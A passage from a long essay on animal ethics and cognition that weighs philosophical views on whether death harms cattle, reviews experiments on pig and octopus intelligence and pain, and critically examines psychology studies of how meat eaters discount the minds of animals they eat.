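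Even on his reading, cattle are aware of themselves only as a one-year-old baby is, as something that moves and makes things happen. He finds no evidence that they think of themselves as having a past and a future, or that they understand what others believe. As far as he knows, nobody has given cattle the mirror test, in which an experimenter secretly marks an animal's face and watches whether it uses a mirror to find the mark. Cattle have poor eyesight, so a test based on smell might suit them better. Comstock replies that the possibility of a better test is no reason to believe cattle would pass it.

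He concludes that the burden of proof has shifted from people who object to eating beef to people who eat it. Beef eaters must now refute the evidence on pain and desire or find new evidence against it. This seems right about pain. But someone could accept all these experimental results and still say that a wish lasting half a minute is not much to lose. To answer that, we need to know why killing harms anyone.

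### What the cow loses

Singer argues that foresight makes killing worse because killing frustrates preferences. Beings who understand that they exist over time can have preferences about their future, so they have more to lose than beings who do not. Killing a thirty-year-old woman frustrates her plans for her career, her retirement and her children, whereas killing a cow may frustrate only her desire to reach some nearby grass.

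Some philosophers go further and think that death is not bad for cattle at all. Christopher Belshaw holds that death is bad only for beings with categorical desires, Bernard Williams's term for desires that do not depend on being alive and so can give one a reason to go on living. A bedridden woman who is tired of life may still want painkillers if she is going to be alive, but that desire gives her no reason to live.

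Ben Bradley, in *Is Death Bad for a Cow?*, replies with the example of a cow that sees some grass, sets off towards it and dies instantly when a cannonball hits her. Her desire for the grass was not conditional on her staying alive. Bradley also doubts that the victim's desires at the moment of death are all that count. If the woman who is tired of life would have found new things to live for within a few days, dying before then was a misfortune for her. Ruth Cigman sets a higher bar. She holds that death is bad only for a being that understands it, which would mean that death is not bad for a toddler.

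Sencerz (2023), in *Toward a Moderate Hierarchical View About the Moral Status of Animals*, borrows a distinction between what is in someone's interest and what they take an interest in. Exercise can be in a man's interest even if he takes no interest in it, and staying alive can likewise be in a cow's interest although she never thinks about it.

McMahan gives foresight a smaller role. On his time-relative interest account, the harm of death depends on how much good the victim would have had and how strongly memories, desires and intentions would have linked the victim to its future self. He thinks that most animals are "largely psychologically unconnected to themselves in the future", so their deaths are bad for them, but less bad than the same loss would be for a person.

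Bradley instead counts the lost good in full, whatever the victim's foresight. On his view, death is bad for an individual if it makes her whole life contain less well-being than it would otherwise have contained, and the cow's death does this. The table compares his view with McMahan's, using invented numbers and assuming that a good year is worth 1 to either victim.

| | Cow killed at 2 | Woman killed at 30 |
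|---|---|---|
| Good years lost | 14 | 50 |
| Harm if lost good counts in full | 14 | 50 |
| Strength of links to those years (0 to 1) | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Harm on McMahan's account | 1.4 | 40 |

The woman's death is worse either way, because she had longer to live. It is less than four times as bad as the cow's if lost good counts in full, and almost thirty times as bad if weak links reduce the harm. Most people would also say that a year of a woman's life contains more good than a year of a cow's, which would widen both gaps. Bradley is wary of such comparisons, and says he cannot tell whether his dog's life is better or worse than his own.

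David Velleman denies that the well-being in a cow's life can add up to a total. She can have good moments, but she cannot care about her life as a whole, and Velleman thinks nothing can be good for an individual who cannot care about it. Bradley compares two possible futures for a cow. In one she is tortured constantly until she dies, and in the other she is happy and free. If Velleman is right, neither future is better for her than the other. Bradley thinks this cannot be right, and it is hard to disagree. A school class can be happier overall this year than last even if no pupil has ever thought about the happiness of the class. Similarly, a cow's life can have a total of well-being even if she cannot care about her life as a whole.

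Story (2023), in *The Badness of Death for Sociable Cattle*, questions McMahan's assumption about weak links. Feral cows and calves live in stable herds and recognise one another by call and smell. Calves form attachments to others of their age that can last for years, and mothers continue to graze with their offspring and lick them after they are fully grown. A cow's relationships with a calf that expects her milk and a dominant cow whose threats she can read give her life a continuity that the idea of an animal living moment by moment leaves out. The evidence shows that the links exist but not how strong they are, since a cow may look for the same companion every morning without looking forward to seeing her next year.

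Story also thinks that death harms cattle by destroying these relationships, which are valuable to them for their own sake. He thinks this is true even of a cow with nothing good ahead of her. If a man smashes a vase that someone else would have smashed an hour later, he has still done something bad to its owner. If killing were bad only because of the good an animal loses, there would be nothing bad about killing one whose future on the farm is miserable. But farming often breaks these relationships before slaughter. American beef calves usually leave their mothers at six to ten months and may change groups several times before they are killed, and dairy farmers often take calves away within hours of birth. On Story's account, death is then less bad for a dairy cow in one way, but only because people have already deprived her of the relationships it would have destroyed.

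Regan starts from the cow's value rather than from how much she loses by dying. In *The Case for Animal Rights* (1983) he argued that every "subject-of-a-life" has equal inherent value. A subject-of-a-life has beliefs, desires, memories, feelings and a sense of the future, including its own. It acts to get what it wants, and its life goes well or badly for it, whatever use it is to others. Regan thought that mentally normal mammals over a year old qualify. The cow in the example is two, so on his view killing her for food violates her rights, even if the killing is painless and her plans are short-term.

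Comstock thinks that cattle qualify too, but it is debatable whether they have a sense of their own future, which is on Regan's list. By Comstock's own account, a cow can aim at something half a minute away but has no idea of herself as lasting beyond that. Regan offered the list as sufficient for inherent value and did not claim that it was necessary, so a cow without a sense of her own future might still have inherent value, but that would need a different argument.

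Regan did let mental capacities matter in emergencies. Sencerz imagines three men and a dog in a lifeboat that can hold only three, and doubts that a view like Regan's can easily explain why the dog should go overboard. Regan's explanation was that a human would lose far more opportunities by dying than a dog would, and so would be harmed more. This explanation does not apply to people choosing between beef and beans, because they are not in an emergency.

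A view that ranks beings by their minds can also forbid killing cattle for beef. Sencerz defends a principle of Donald VanDeVeer's that weighs both the parties' mental capacities and the importance of what each stands to lose. A person's life takes priority over a cow's, and in some cases so does something the person would find very hard to do without. But the principle forbids sacrificing an animal's basic interests for something trivial, such as a fly-swatter made from a wildebeest's tail. If the pleasure of eating beef is trivial in this sense, the cow's lower rank does not make it permissible to kill her for it.

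### Varner's three classes

In *Personhood, Ethics, and Animal Cognition*, the American philosopher Gary Varner used foresight to sort animals into classes. According to Berkey's (2012) review, Varner's persons are beings who can tell the story of their own lives and try to live up to it. This takes language, and on present evidence only humans have enough of it. Near-persons cannot tell such a story but have a conscious sense of their own past and future, so they can relive good and bad experiences and dread what is coming. The merely sentient feel pleasure and pain but live more or less in the present. Varner thinks the lives of persons matter more than those of near-persons, and those of near-persons more than those of the merely sentient.

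His example of an animal that may seem to plan but does not is the squirrel. It wants to get this acorn into its store, and is satisfied when it does. It has no idea that it is preparing for winter, so it cannot be pleased at having stored enough.

Varner looks for near-persons using three kinds of evidence:

- Signs that an animal remembers particular events in its own past. Scrub jays, rats, dolphins and gorillas show something like this.
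- Recognising itself in a mirror. Chimpanzees do, and elephants, dolphins and bonobos very probably do.
- Acting on what others believe or want. Researchers disagree about how to interpret most of the evidence for this.

On this basis he counts great apes, elephants, the crow family, and whales and dolphins as near-persons, with weaker cases for parrots, monkeys and rats. In another review, Andrews (2014) describes these as animals that people "probably ought not make a regular meal of". Cattle are not on the list, and Varner thinks a reasonable case can be made for eating small amounts of beef from cattle that graze on open land.

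Varner insists that people have to decide on the evidence they have now and revise their decisions later. This is sensible, but it favours animals that scientists have studied, because a cow that nobody has tested falls into the same class as an animal that has failed every test. Varner's scheme also has no class for Betsy, who is neither stuck in the present nor able to remember her childhood. Comstock (2017), in *Far-Persons*, proposes a fourth class for animals whose conscious goals reach minutes ahead, perhaps as far as an hour. He thinks that they deserve protection because some humans have minds like theirs. His example in *Concerning Cattle* is Brooke Greenberg, who at twenty could look no more than a few seconds ahead because of a congenital condition. Nobody thought it permissible to kill her. This is the species overlap argument, applied to killing instead of pain.

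Berkey accepts that a conscious sense of past and future raises an animal's moral status but doubts that storytelling does. He thinks complex plans and desires would explain just as well why human lives matter more. One advantage of this view is that scientists can look for plans in an animal that has no language.

### Can another cow take her place?

Suppose that a pasture has room for one cow at a time. Over sixteen years the farmer could keep one cow until she dies of old age, or eight cows in succession, killing each at two. Either way, there are sixteen years of good cow life, and the second option also provides a lot of beef. If only total welfare matters, killing each cow is no loss as long as another takes her place. This is the replaceability argument. Leslie Stephen gave a version of it in 1896, when he wrote that the pig has a stronger interest than anyone in the demand for bacon.

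In *Animal Liberation* (1975), Singer rejected the argument that creating a new animal can make up for killing another, but he later accepted that it might hold for animals with no sense of their own future. He thought self-conscious beings were different, because a new person's satisfied preferences do not make up for the frustrated plans of the one who died. So for Singer, whether one being can replace another depends on foresight. If a cow can look ahead only half a minute, she has no long-term plans to frustrate, and a new cow's satisfied desires might make up for her death.

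The most obvious objection is that the argument would also justify killing people. Varner, who follows the British utilitarian R. M. Hare, accepts that even persons are replaceable in theory, when one thinks purely in terms of total welfare, but he protects them through the rules he recommends for everyday conduct. The philosopher Nicolas Delon argues that such rules cannot ask farmers both to respect their animals' lives and to regard the animals as replaceable. It is hard to imagine a farmer respecting a cow's life while believing that nothing is lost if he replaces her with another.

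Another objection is that a new cow's good life does nothing for the old one. On the accounts under which death harms a cow, the harm is in her own life, and killing cattle at two means eight early deaths in the time one cow could have lived into old age. A defender of replaceability can accept that each cow is worse off for dying young and reply that the next cow's life compensates for the loss, but that compensation goes to a different cow. If Story is right that cattle care which animal they graze beside, a new cow also can't replace the old one in her companions' lives.

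The philosopher Nick Zangwill makes a stronger claim, that people have a duty to eat meat. He agrees that people have obligations to animals because animals are conscious. Conscious animals can flourish in a way that matters, but cows, sheep and chickens would not exist in any numbers unless people ate them. Since the practice of eating them gives them good lives, Zangwill concludes that people should continue it. The argument doesn't cover animals whose lives are bad, so it doesn't defend most factory farming.

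Even for well-kept cattle, it is doubtful that the practice benefits the animals it brings into existence. McMahan points out that "better for" is a comparison. If a cow had never existed, there would have been no cow to be worse off, so existing cannot be better for her than not existing. The English campaigner Henry Salt made a similar point in 1914 against what he called the "logic of the larder", and added that this logic would justify almost any treatment of animals that people had bred. Even if existing can be good for a cow without being better for her than the alternative, giving someone a good life does not normally confer the right to end it. Parents, for example, have no such right over their children.

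McMahan also describes a case that is difficult for his own side. He imagines animals genetically engineered to die painlessly at the age when farmers would otherwise kill them. Breeding them for food seems to him as wrong as benign carnivorism, yet nobody kills them, and he finds it hard to explain what duty to the animals it would violate. They lose no years they could have had, so if breeding them is wrong, the reason must be something other than the loss of a future.

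An ordinary cow killed at two loses fourteen years of life. Zangwill's argument gives people a reason to keep cattle that live well, and most farmers could not afford to keep beef cattle into old age without selling them for meat. This explains why farmers kill cattle at two, but it does not show that the cattle have no interest in living longer.

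## Pigs: known to be clever, and eaten

Comstock argued about cattle because few people think cattle are clever. Many people accept that pigs are intelligent and eat them anyway, so pigs test whether people who call intelligence a ground for good treatment mean it. They also raise the question of how strong the evidence is, because popular claims about pigs, such as that they play video games and are smarter than dogs, come from a handful of small experiments.

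### What pigs can do

The video games go back to a doctoral thesis that Candace Croney finished at Pennsylvania State University in 1999. Croney and Boysen (2021) published the results more than twenty years later in *Acquisition of a Joystick-Operated Video Task by Pigs (Sus scrofa)*. Four pigs learned to move a white cursor on a computer screen by pushing a joystick with their snouts. When the cursor touched a blue wall at the edge of the screen, the computer made a "bloop" and a dispenser dropped a pellet of dog food. At first all four edges were blue, so any push succeeded. As a pig improved, the program removed walls until only one was left, in a random position. A pig pushing at random would hit that wall with its first movement a quarter of the time.

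The table gives each pig's success on its last fifty trials at each level.

| Pig | Breed | Time in training | One wall (chance 25%) | Two walls (chance 50%) | Three walls (chance 75%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hamlet | Yorkshire | about 12 weeks | 48% | 78% | 80% |
| Omelet | Yorkshire | about 12 weeks | 42% | 70% | 74% |
| Ebony | Panepinto micro pig | 15 months | 34% | 56% | 84% |
| Ivory | Panepinto micro pig | 15 months | 76% | 68% | 84% |

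Hamlet, Omelet and Ivory clearly beat chance on the single wall. Croney and Boysen count Ebony as well, but 34% is 17 hits in 50, and random pushing would produce at least that many about one time in ten. Ebony also hit the wall every time it was on the left and never when it was on the right, which suggests a habit of pushing left as much as an understanding of the cursor.

Earlier researchers judged that a monkey or chimpanzee understood the task once more than 90% of a block of 100 trials were at the one-wall level or harder. No pig met this standard. All four pigs were far-sighted, and they couldn't easily watch the screen while pushing with their snouts, so they often had to alternate between the two. Croney and Boysen think these problems explain much of the gap, but say the pigs may also not have fully grasped the idea. They recommend touchscreens for future work.

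The Yorkshires, an ordinary farm breed, had to stop because they outgrew the test pen. Ivory, the best player, was two years old at the start and practised for more than a year. Farmers usually send pigs to slaughter at about six months, so pigs raised for pork rarely live long enough to receive the same training.

Studies disagree on whether pigs can use a mirror to find food. In 2009 Donald Broom and two students at Cambridge gave eight young pigs five hours to get used to a mirror, then placed it so that it showed a bowl of food behind a barrier. Science News' *Pigs use mirrors* reported that seven of the eight went round the barrier and found the food, whereas most pigs that had never seen a mirror searched behind the glass. In *Lack of mirror use by pigs to locate food* (2014), Gieling, Mijdam and colleagues followed Broom's procedure as closely as they could, and only two of eleven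 pigs found the bowl. They then tested eleven more, taking steps to make the pigs notice the mirror. These pigs noticed it sooner, but only one found the food.

Seven of eight pigs succeeded in using a mirror in one laboratory, and three of 22 did in another. The two teams may have used different genetic lines of pig, or the first result may have been partly luck. Gieling and colleagues suggest that using a mirror is near the limit of what pigs of that age can do. Neither experiment tested whether pigs recognise themselves. Broom did try the mirror test on pigs, and they took no notice of their marks, which he found unsurprising because pigs often have marks on them anyway.

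The evidence for memory in pigs is stronger. In *Testing spatial working memory in pigs using an automated T-maze*, Allen, Murphy and colleagues (2023) rewarded nine pigs for turning the opposite way from their last turn. To do this after a delay, a pig has to remember that turn. The pigs were right about 95% of the time after five seconds, 86% after one minute, 77% after two and 64% after four, where guessing would give 50%. They did not need to learn the rule, because pigs looking for food naturally alternate. The task therefore measures how long a pig can remember one fact, which here was a few minutes.

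Other memories last longer. Marino and Colvin describe an experiment in which pigs spent two days with an object and still preferred a new one five days later. In another, pigs that had found two stores of food and could return to only one usually chose the larger.

Pigs can also learn by watching. Veit, Weißhaupt and colleagues (2023), in *Emulative learning of a two-step task in free-ranging domestic pigs*, hid food in a box with a sliding lid, which a wooden plug held in place. A pig had to pull out the plug and then push the lid aside. Eight of the 36 pigs that had seen the box open solved the task on their first try, compared with none of the 22 that had not.

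Some of the 36 pigs watched another pig open the box and some watched a person. For others, a hidden experimenter pulled fishing lines so that the plug and lid seemed to move by themselves. These displays worked about as well as the live demonstrations, so the pigs probably learned mostly that the plug and lid could move. Only pigs that had seen somebody pull the plug's rope spent much time pulling it themselves. The result is modest, since 28 of the 36 failed on the first try. The comparison with pigs tested without demonstrations is also imperfect, because the researchers ran that test four years earlier and half of the 36 had taken part in it, without success.

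Pigs competing for food show something more like strategy. In *Post-weaning social and cognitive performance of piglets*, a low-ranking piglet learns which of several buckets holds food, then goes back for it with a dominant pen mate that doesn't know. Marino and Colvin report that in earlier experiments of this type, the ignorant pig followed the informed one and pushed it off the food. Informed pigs then became more likely to go for the food when they had a good chance of getting there first. Marino and Colvin compare this to behaviour that researchers call tactical deception in apes. A simpler explanation is that a pig learns by experience to wait until the other pig is far enough away.

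### What "as smart as a dog" can mean

Marino and Colvin write that dogs did worse than pigs at using the joystick. They cite "Croney, 2014" for this, but that work is missing from their reference list, and Croney and Boysen's paper reports no test of dogs. So the most striking comparison between the two species has no published experiment that a reader could check.

Attila Andics's group at Eötvös Loránd University in Budapest has compared pigs and dogs that live as pets. In *Who turns to the human?* (2020), Pérez Fraga, Gerencsér and colleagues gave ten miniature pigs and 19 dogs a box with food inside and a loose lid. All ten pigs opened it on at least three of five tries, but only 12 of the dogs did. The pigs took 6.5 seconds on average, and those 12 dogs took 12.8. The researchers then fixed the lid shut. Over the next 90 seconds, the pigs worked at the box for about 51 seconds and the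 dogs for 25. The dogs spent more than twice as long as the pigs looking at the people in the room, and looked back and forth between the people and the box, apparently to get help.

The box suited pigs, which push things with their snouts all day, so the results don't establish that pigs are better at solving problems and dogs at communicating. In *Out-of-reach rewards elicit human-oriented referential communicative behaviours in family dogs* (2023), pigs again failed to look back and forth between a person and food they wanted. In *Companion pigs alternate orientation between humans and snout-inaccessible targets* (2025), Pérez Fraga, Lehoczki and Andics suspected that food at floor level was making pigs root instead of asking. They put the food on a table or shelf, too high for a snout, and tested 14 pigs and 18 dogs. This time the pigs looked back and forth more when there was food than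 when there was none, but still less than the dogs.

Researchers only had to raise a bowl of food off the floor to reveal an ability in pigs that earlier experiments had missed. This is a reason to be careful in interpreting any animal's failure on such tests, including failures by cattle and chickens, which fewer researchers have studied.

"As smart as a dog" can therefore mean that pigs did at least as well as similar dogs on some particular task, but not that a pig's total intelligence equals a dog's, because there is no agreed way to add up the tasks. Even a single task can be hard to score. A dog that gives up on a locked box and looks at its owner has stopped working on the problem, but it is clever to ask the one person who can open the box.

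In *Are Pigs as Smart as Dogs, and Does It Really Matter?*, the ethologist Marc Bekoff says that comparing the intelligence of different species tells us little of importance. He worries that people will use such rankings to excuse cruelty to the animals ranked lowest. Bekoff is not a critic of the campaign, since he advises the Farm Sanctuary project that paid for Marino and Colvin's review.

Nothing in these experiments suggests that dogs are much more intelligent than pigs. Each species is better at some things, and the differences are small enough that changing the height of a shelf can alter them. This is enough to answer people who eat pigs but not dogs and give intelligence as the reason, without having to rank the two species.

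### Crates and gas

Many sows give birth in farrowing crates, metal frames in which a sow has just enough room to stand up and lie down but cannot turn round. Farmers use the crates to stop sows from crushing their piglets, and typically keep a sow in one from a few days before the birth until they wean the litter three or four weeks later.

Marino and Colvin describe an experiment in which researchers let female pigs choose between two crates, one that held them for 30 minutes and one that held them for four hours. The pigs usually chose the shorter confinement, so they could tell the crates apart and remembered how long each one held them. But they did not hesitate to enter the four-hour crate, and the researchers concluded that they did not mind it very much. Sows stay in farrowing crates for more than a hundred times as long as four hours.

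Marino and Colvin cite research in which piglets from a more complex environment became more socially and mentally developed than piglets from standard farrowing crates. Pigs play more when they have things to explore and develop abnormal behaviour when they have too little. Research on cognition shows what a pig needs without any ranking of species. An animal that searches, roots and remembers can suffer from having nothing to do. Someone who believes in equal consideration can therefore say that pigs should have straw to root in and room to turn round, without claiming that pigs matter more than less intelligent animals.

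British abattoirs stun most pigs with carbon dioxide before slaughter. Machinery lowers the pigs in groups into a pit of the gas, which forms an acid on wet surfaces such as the eyes and the lining of the nose. The pigs gasp and often struggle before they lose consciousness. In 2020 the European Food Safety Authority said that high concentrations of the gas are highly aversive to pigs and cause pain, fear and respiratory distress. Abattoirs like the method because workers can move pigs in groups and handle them less.

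Gasping for breath doesn't require intelligence, and it is presumably just as bad for an animal that could never learn to use a joystick. Pigs may also suffer more because they are sensitive to one another. In an experiment that Marino and Colvin describe, two pigs in each group of six learned to associate music with either food or isolation and handling. When the music signalled something unpleasant, untrained pigs near a frightened pig also became alert and put their ears back, although the music alone had no effect on them. If the same thing happens as pigs are moved into the gas, each pig's fear adds to that of its neighbours.

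In December 2025 the British government promised, in its animal welfare strategy for England, to move away from farrowing crates and to deal with the welfare problems of carbon dioxide stunning. Pigs' capacity to feel pain and distress could justify both reforms, however clever pigs are. Broom hoped that intelligence would also help. He told Science News that people are less likely to treat a clever animal as an object or as a machine for producing food. Psychologists have tested this claim.

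### Does it matter to pork eaters that pigs are clever?

Most people care about animals and also eat them, which psychologists call the meat paradox. In *When meat gets personal, animals' minds matter less*, Piazza and Loughnan (2016) propose as an explanation that people think intelligence is morally important but set it aside when the intelligent animal is one they eat. The paper reports three main studies, all online.

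In the first study, 59 Americans imagined that scientists on another planet had discovered an animal called the trablan. Half read that trablans were inquisitive, used tools and could learn simple rules, and the other half read that they could do none of this. One of the scientists then proposed hunting and eating trablans, although the expedition had enough food. The hunt was opposed by 93.5% of those who had read about clever trablans and 60.7% of those who had read about dull ones. On a seven-point scale of moral standing, clever trablans scored 5.2 and dull ones 3.7. Meat-lovers answered much as other people did. In a follow-up, intelligence still made a difference when the scientists were running out of food.

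So people do consider an animal's intelligence when they have no stake in the answer. But most of them also voted to spare the dull trablans when there was other food, so intelligence was not the only thing they cared about.

The second study tested whether pigs were an exception. Piazza and Loughnan analysed the answers of 143 British people who ate pork. Each read about one animal: a pig, a tapir (a pig-like mammal that people eat in parts of Asia and South America) or a trablan. The text described the animal as either cleverer or duller than a dog, and only the name differed between species. Everyone then learned that people farmed and ate the animal, and that farmers kept it in solitary confinement and abused it. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how bad and how guilty they felt about eating the animal and about its treatment, and how wrong it was to eat it. The animal's "moral standing"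 was the average of these five ratings.

The third study used only pigs, with 117 British participants. Some gave their own reactions, and others imagined how "John", who owns a dog and loves bacon, would react to learning the same information. This table gives the average ratings from both studies. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least that large if intelligence had no effect. Psychologists usually call a result significant when the p-value is below .05.

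| | Described as dull | Described as clever | Difference | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2: tapirs | 62 | 78 | 16 | .023 |
| Study 2: trablans | 54 | 77 | 23 | < .001 |
| Study 2: pigs | 44 | 53 | 9 | .196 |
| Study 3: pigs, John's reaction | 29 | 60 | 30 | < .001 |
| Study 3: pigs, own reaction | 33 | 43 | 9 | .14 |

Piazza and Loughnan conclude that intelligence mattered for tapirs and trablans but "had no impact" for pigs. Their results do not quite support this. A significant effect for some animals and a non-significant one for another do not show that the effects differ. That requires a test of the interaction, which gave p = .319 in Study 2. If intelligence mattered equally for all three animals, results at least this uneven would still occur by chance almost a third of the time. The estimate for pigs was also very uncertain, with a range from a fall of 5 points to a rise of 23,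 which includes the 16-point rise for tapirs.

In Study 3 the interaction was significant (p = .018), and Piazza and Loughnan found it again when they combined two earlier sets of data from 168 people (p = .002). People expected the facts about pigs to move John more than the facts moved them. But this is a different finding, because it compares two points of view on the same animal, and no group gave its own reaction to an animal it did not eat. Perhaps people overestimate how much any surprising fact will affect somebody else. The story may also have given them a hint, because readers may expect a man who loves bacon and discovers that pigs are cleverer than dogs to have a change of heart.

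People's own ratings of pigs rose by about nine points in both studies. Combined, the two results are borderline significant, which suggests that learning about pigs' intelligence has a small effect on pork eaters. Neither study measured whether anyone ate less pork afterwards.

A stronger result in Study 2 comes from comparing equally clever animals. When people read the same description of a clever animal, they gave it a score of 53 if it was a pig and about 78 if it was a tapir or a trablan. A preliminary study of 89 Americans found a similar gap. Participants knew that people farmed all three animals for food, so being food does not by itself explain the gap. The obvious explanation is that the participants themselves ate pigs, but they could have had other reasons, such as a belief that tapirs are rare. Repeating the study where people eat tapirs and not pigs would be a useful check.

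### Denying, disregarding and avoiding

Piazza and Loughnan's participants accepted that the pigs were clever. Those who read the flattering description rated the pigs' intelligence at about 5.6 out of 7, as high as the tapirs', but gave it less weight. Earlier research found that people sometimes deny the intelligence itself. In a 2012 paper by Brock Bastian, Steve Loughnan and colleagues, meat eaters attributed fewer mental capacities to an animal after reading that it was going to an abattoir than after reading that it was moving to another paddock.

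A third possibility is that people avoid learning about the intelligence of the animals they eat. Leach, Piazza and colleagues looked for this in five studies of British and American meat eaters, reported in *Unpalatable truths* (2022). They measured how committed each person was to eating meat, with statements such as "I don't want to eat meals without meat", and then how the person dealt with information about animals' minds.

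In the first study, with 311 people, the more committed meat eaters were more likely to say they would rather not know about the sentience of farm animals. The correlation was .26, on a scale where 0 is no relationship and 1 is a perfect one. The next two studies offered 429 people scientific articles about pigs and dogs. Committed meat eaters were less interested than others in articles about clever pigs, but no less interested in articles about clever dogs or stupid pigs. A general dislike of reading about animals would have lowered their interest in all three.

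In the last two studies, 707 people browsed a mock website, either a scientific article or an online butcher's shop, while pop-ups appeared with facts about animals' minds. The more committed people were to meat, the faster they closed pop-ups about pigs, cows and chickens, but commitment made no difference to how long they spent on pop-ups about dogs, cats and horses. The pop-ups also linked to further information. Contrary to the prediction, commitment to meat was not clearly related to clicking the link, perhaps because only 42 people clicked.

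These relationships are weak. With a correlation of .26, commitment to meat accounts for about 7% of the variation in people's wish not to know. The relationships are also only correlations. People who do not care about animals may both eat more meat and find the subject boring, though that would not easily explain why committed meat eaters read about dogs as readily as anyone else. On average, people were more interested in clever pigs than in stupid ones. Leach and colleagues think campaigns about animals' minds can reach people, but will work least well on committed meat eaters who can avoid the information. Piazza and Loughnan likewise doubt that such campaigns can do much on their own to reduce pork eating, but expect them to do better where the audience has no stake, as with Western campaigns against whaling.

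Children seem to place humans less far above animals than adults do. Matti Wilks and colleagues (2021) asked adults and children aged five to nine whom they would save if they could not save everyone. Almost all the adults chose to save one person rather than a hundred pigs or a hundred dogs. Most of the children chose ten pigs over one person, and many valued a dog's life as much as a human's, though they valued pigs less than dogs. The researchers concluded that people probably learn from those around them to place humans so far above animals. This does not settle which group is right, since people also learn true things as they grow up. But adults seem unlikely to reach their view of pigs by discovering how intelligent pigs are.

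### What a bias in using a standard shows about the standard

Even if people ignore intelligence when it would protect an animal they eat, it could still be the right standard. A judge who acquits her guilty friends does not show that guilt is irrelevant to punishment. If intelligence is a good reason to treat dogs well, then this bias means only that people treat pigs worse than their own standard requires.

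The experiments do not show that intelligence is the right standard either, although people readily applied it to an invented animal. People's beliefs may be better evidence about morality when they have nothing at stake than when they are defending what they eat, but those beliefs could still be wrong. It is also unclear whether intelligence itself moved the participants. In earlier work, Piazza and other colleagues had found that people's judgements of an animal's intelligence are closely tied to their judgements of how much it can feel. Someone who reads that trablans use tools may infer that they suffer more. In that case, participants in the first study were using intelligence as evidence of sentience, and by their standard a sentient but unintelligent trablan would deserve the same protection once they knew it could suffer. Piazza and Loughnan did not ask participants how much trablans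 could feel, so both explanations remain open.

The bias does weaken the case for trusting some intuitions. Huemer suspected that bias explained why Caplan gives animal pain less weight, but he had no experiments to support this. The gap between people's judgments of pigs and of equally clever tapirs is some support, and so is the finding that people rate an animal's mind lower when it is going to be slaughtered. If eating an animal makes people value it less, then a meat eater's feeling that a pig's suffering hardly matters is poor evidence that it hardly matters. Caplan could answer that his view is about cows and that he would hold it even as a vegetarian, which would be a good answer if many vegetarians found his premise as obvious as he does.

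Replacing intelligence with sentience would not get rid of the problem. The committed meat eaters in Leach and colleagues' first study did not want to know about sentience, which the study defined for them as the capacity to think, feel and suffer. But intelligence makes it easier to choose convenient evidence, because it consists of several abilities. Somebody who wants to rank dogs higher can cite their skill at communicating with people, and somebody who wants to rank pigs higher can cite the box. A campaigner who cites the seven pigs that found the food with a mirror, and not the 19 that failed to in the later experiment, is choosing evidence in the same way as the pork eater. There is much less room for this with pain, since hardly anyone who has seen pigs breathing carbon dioxide thinks that whether they suffer depends on which test one prefers.

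People can guard against the bias by deciding on the standard before they know which animal it applies to. Before learning the species, they could read about what an animal can do and feel, and how farmers keep and kill it, and say what treatment they would allow. Someone who thinks a clever animal should not spend four weeks in a crate where it cannot turn round would have to say the same of a sow. They could decide instead that intelligence doesn't matter, but then they could not defend the crate by saying that she is only a pig and not very bright.

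## Octopuses: farming banned partly because they are intelligent

Pork eaters seem to give little weight to the intelligence of pigs, but American legislators have taken the intelligence of octopuses into account. Washington and California have both banned octopus farming, and California's legislators listed the animal's intelligence first among their reasons. The bans put no farmer out of business, because nobody was farming octopuses on a large scale anywhere.

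### Learning and solving problems

Octopuses are molluscs, like snails, and their large nervous systems evolved separately from those of vertebrates. In *Sentience in Cephalopod Molluscs*, Schnell, Browning and colleagues reviewed more than 120 studies of octopuses and their relatives and found overwhelming evidence that octopuses can learn complex associations. In one experiment, octopuses learned to approach a coloured ball for a reward, then received a mild electric shock whenever they touched it. They hesitated longer each time and eventually left the ball alone. The evidence on reversal learning, the test Comstock relied on for cattle, is less clear. Octopuses passed it in the 1960s, but Schnell and colleagues cite a 2017 experiment that casts some doubt on this.

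The Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bill to ban octopus farming in California* describes an experiment at the Seattle Aquarium in which eight giant Pacific octopuses met the same two people over two weeks. One person always brought food, and the other always scratched them with a bristly stick. By the end, the octopuses came to the side of the tank for the person with the food. They moved away from the person with the stick and aimed their water jets in that person's direction, ready to escape. This behavior requires memory but not much reasoning.

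Individual octopuses vary widely in problem solving. *Octopus vulgaris Exhibits Interindividual Differences in Behavioural and Problem-Solving Performance* (2023) reports an experiment in which octopuses had to open a transparent box to reach a live crab. Some solved the task repeatedly, while others lost interest or never tried. A separate test placed a crab beside an unfamiliar object. The octopuses that attacked readily despite the object were more likely to open the box, so the box test measured boldness as well as cleverness.

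*Pull or Push*, a study of octopuses solving a puzzle, describes experimental data on octopus cognition as scarce, despite the common octopus's reputation for "vertebrate-like" abilities such as learning by watching other octopuses. *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence* warns against treating an octopus's mind as a lesser version of a human mind, since its body and nervous system are so different from ours.

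### Pain

As with cattle, pulling away from harm does not show that an octopus feels pain. Many nerves in its arms connect to clusters of nerve cells there, and a severed arm still recoils from a pinch. Scientists therefore look for behaviour that a reflex cannot explain.

The neurobiologist Robyn Crook published the best-known experiment in 2021. She let each octopus choose between chambers, injected dilute acetic acid into one of its arms, and shut it in the chamber it had preferred. She then numbed the arm with the anaesthetic lidocaine and moved the octopus to a chamber it had liked less. About five hours later, she let it choose again. According to Scientific American's *Octopus 'Teachers' Demonstrate They Feel Emotional Pain*, seven octopuses consistently chose the chamber where their arm had been numb. Seven others, which had received salt water instead of acid, went back to the chamber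 they had first preferred.

*Artificial Intelligence and Metazoan Nervous Systems*, a review of how scientists infer suffering, explains a gap in the experiment that Schnell and colleagues also noticed. Crook had no group that received acid in one chamber and then salt water, rather than lidocaine, in the other. The octopuses may have chosen the second chamber only because their arms had stung in the first. Their choice would still be evidence of pain, but it would be weaker evidence that they valued relief.

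Octopuses also look after their injuries. Crook's octopuses groomed the injection site with their beaks and stripped away some of the skin, which octopuses do not do after a crush or a cut. In another study, researchers crushed one arm on each of five algae octopuses. The animals held the wound in their beaks for at least ten minutes, and six hours later three were wrapping uninjured arms around the wound.

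Schnell and colleagues assess animals against eight criteria for sentience, which cover the nervous system and behaviour. Octopuses meet all but one, trading pain off against reward. They stop attacking hermit crabs that carry stinging anemones, but nobody has run a properly controlled test of whether they will accept more stings for better food. No single criterion proves sentience, but Schnell and colleagues call the overall evidence very strong.

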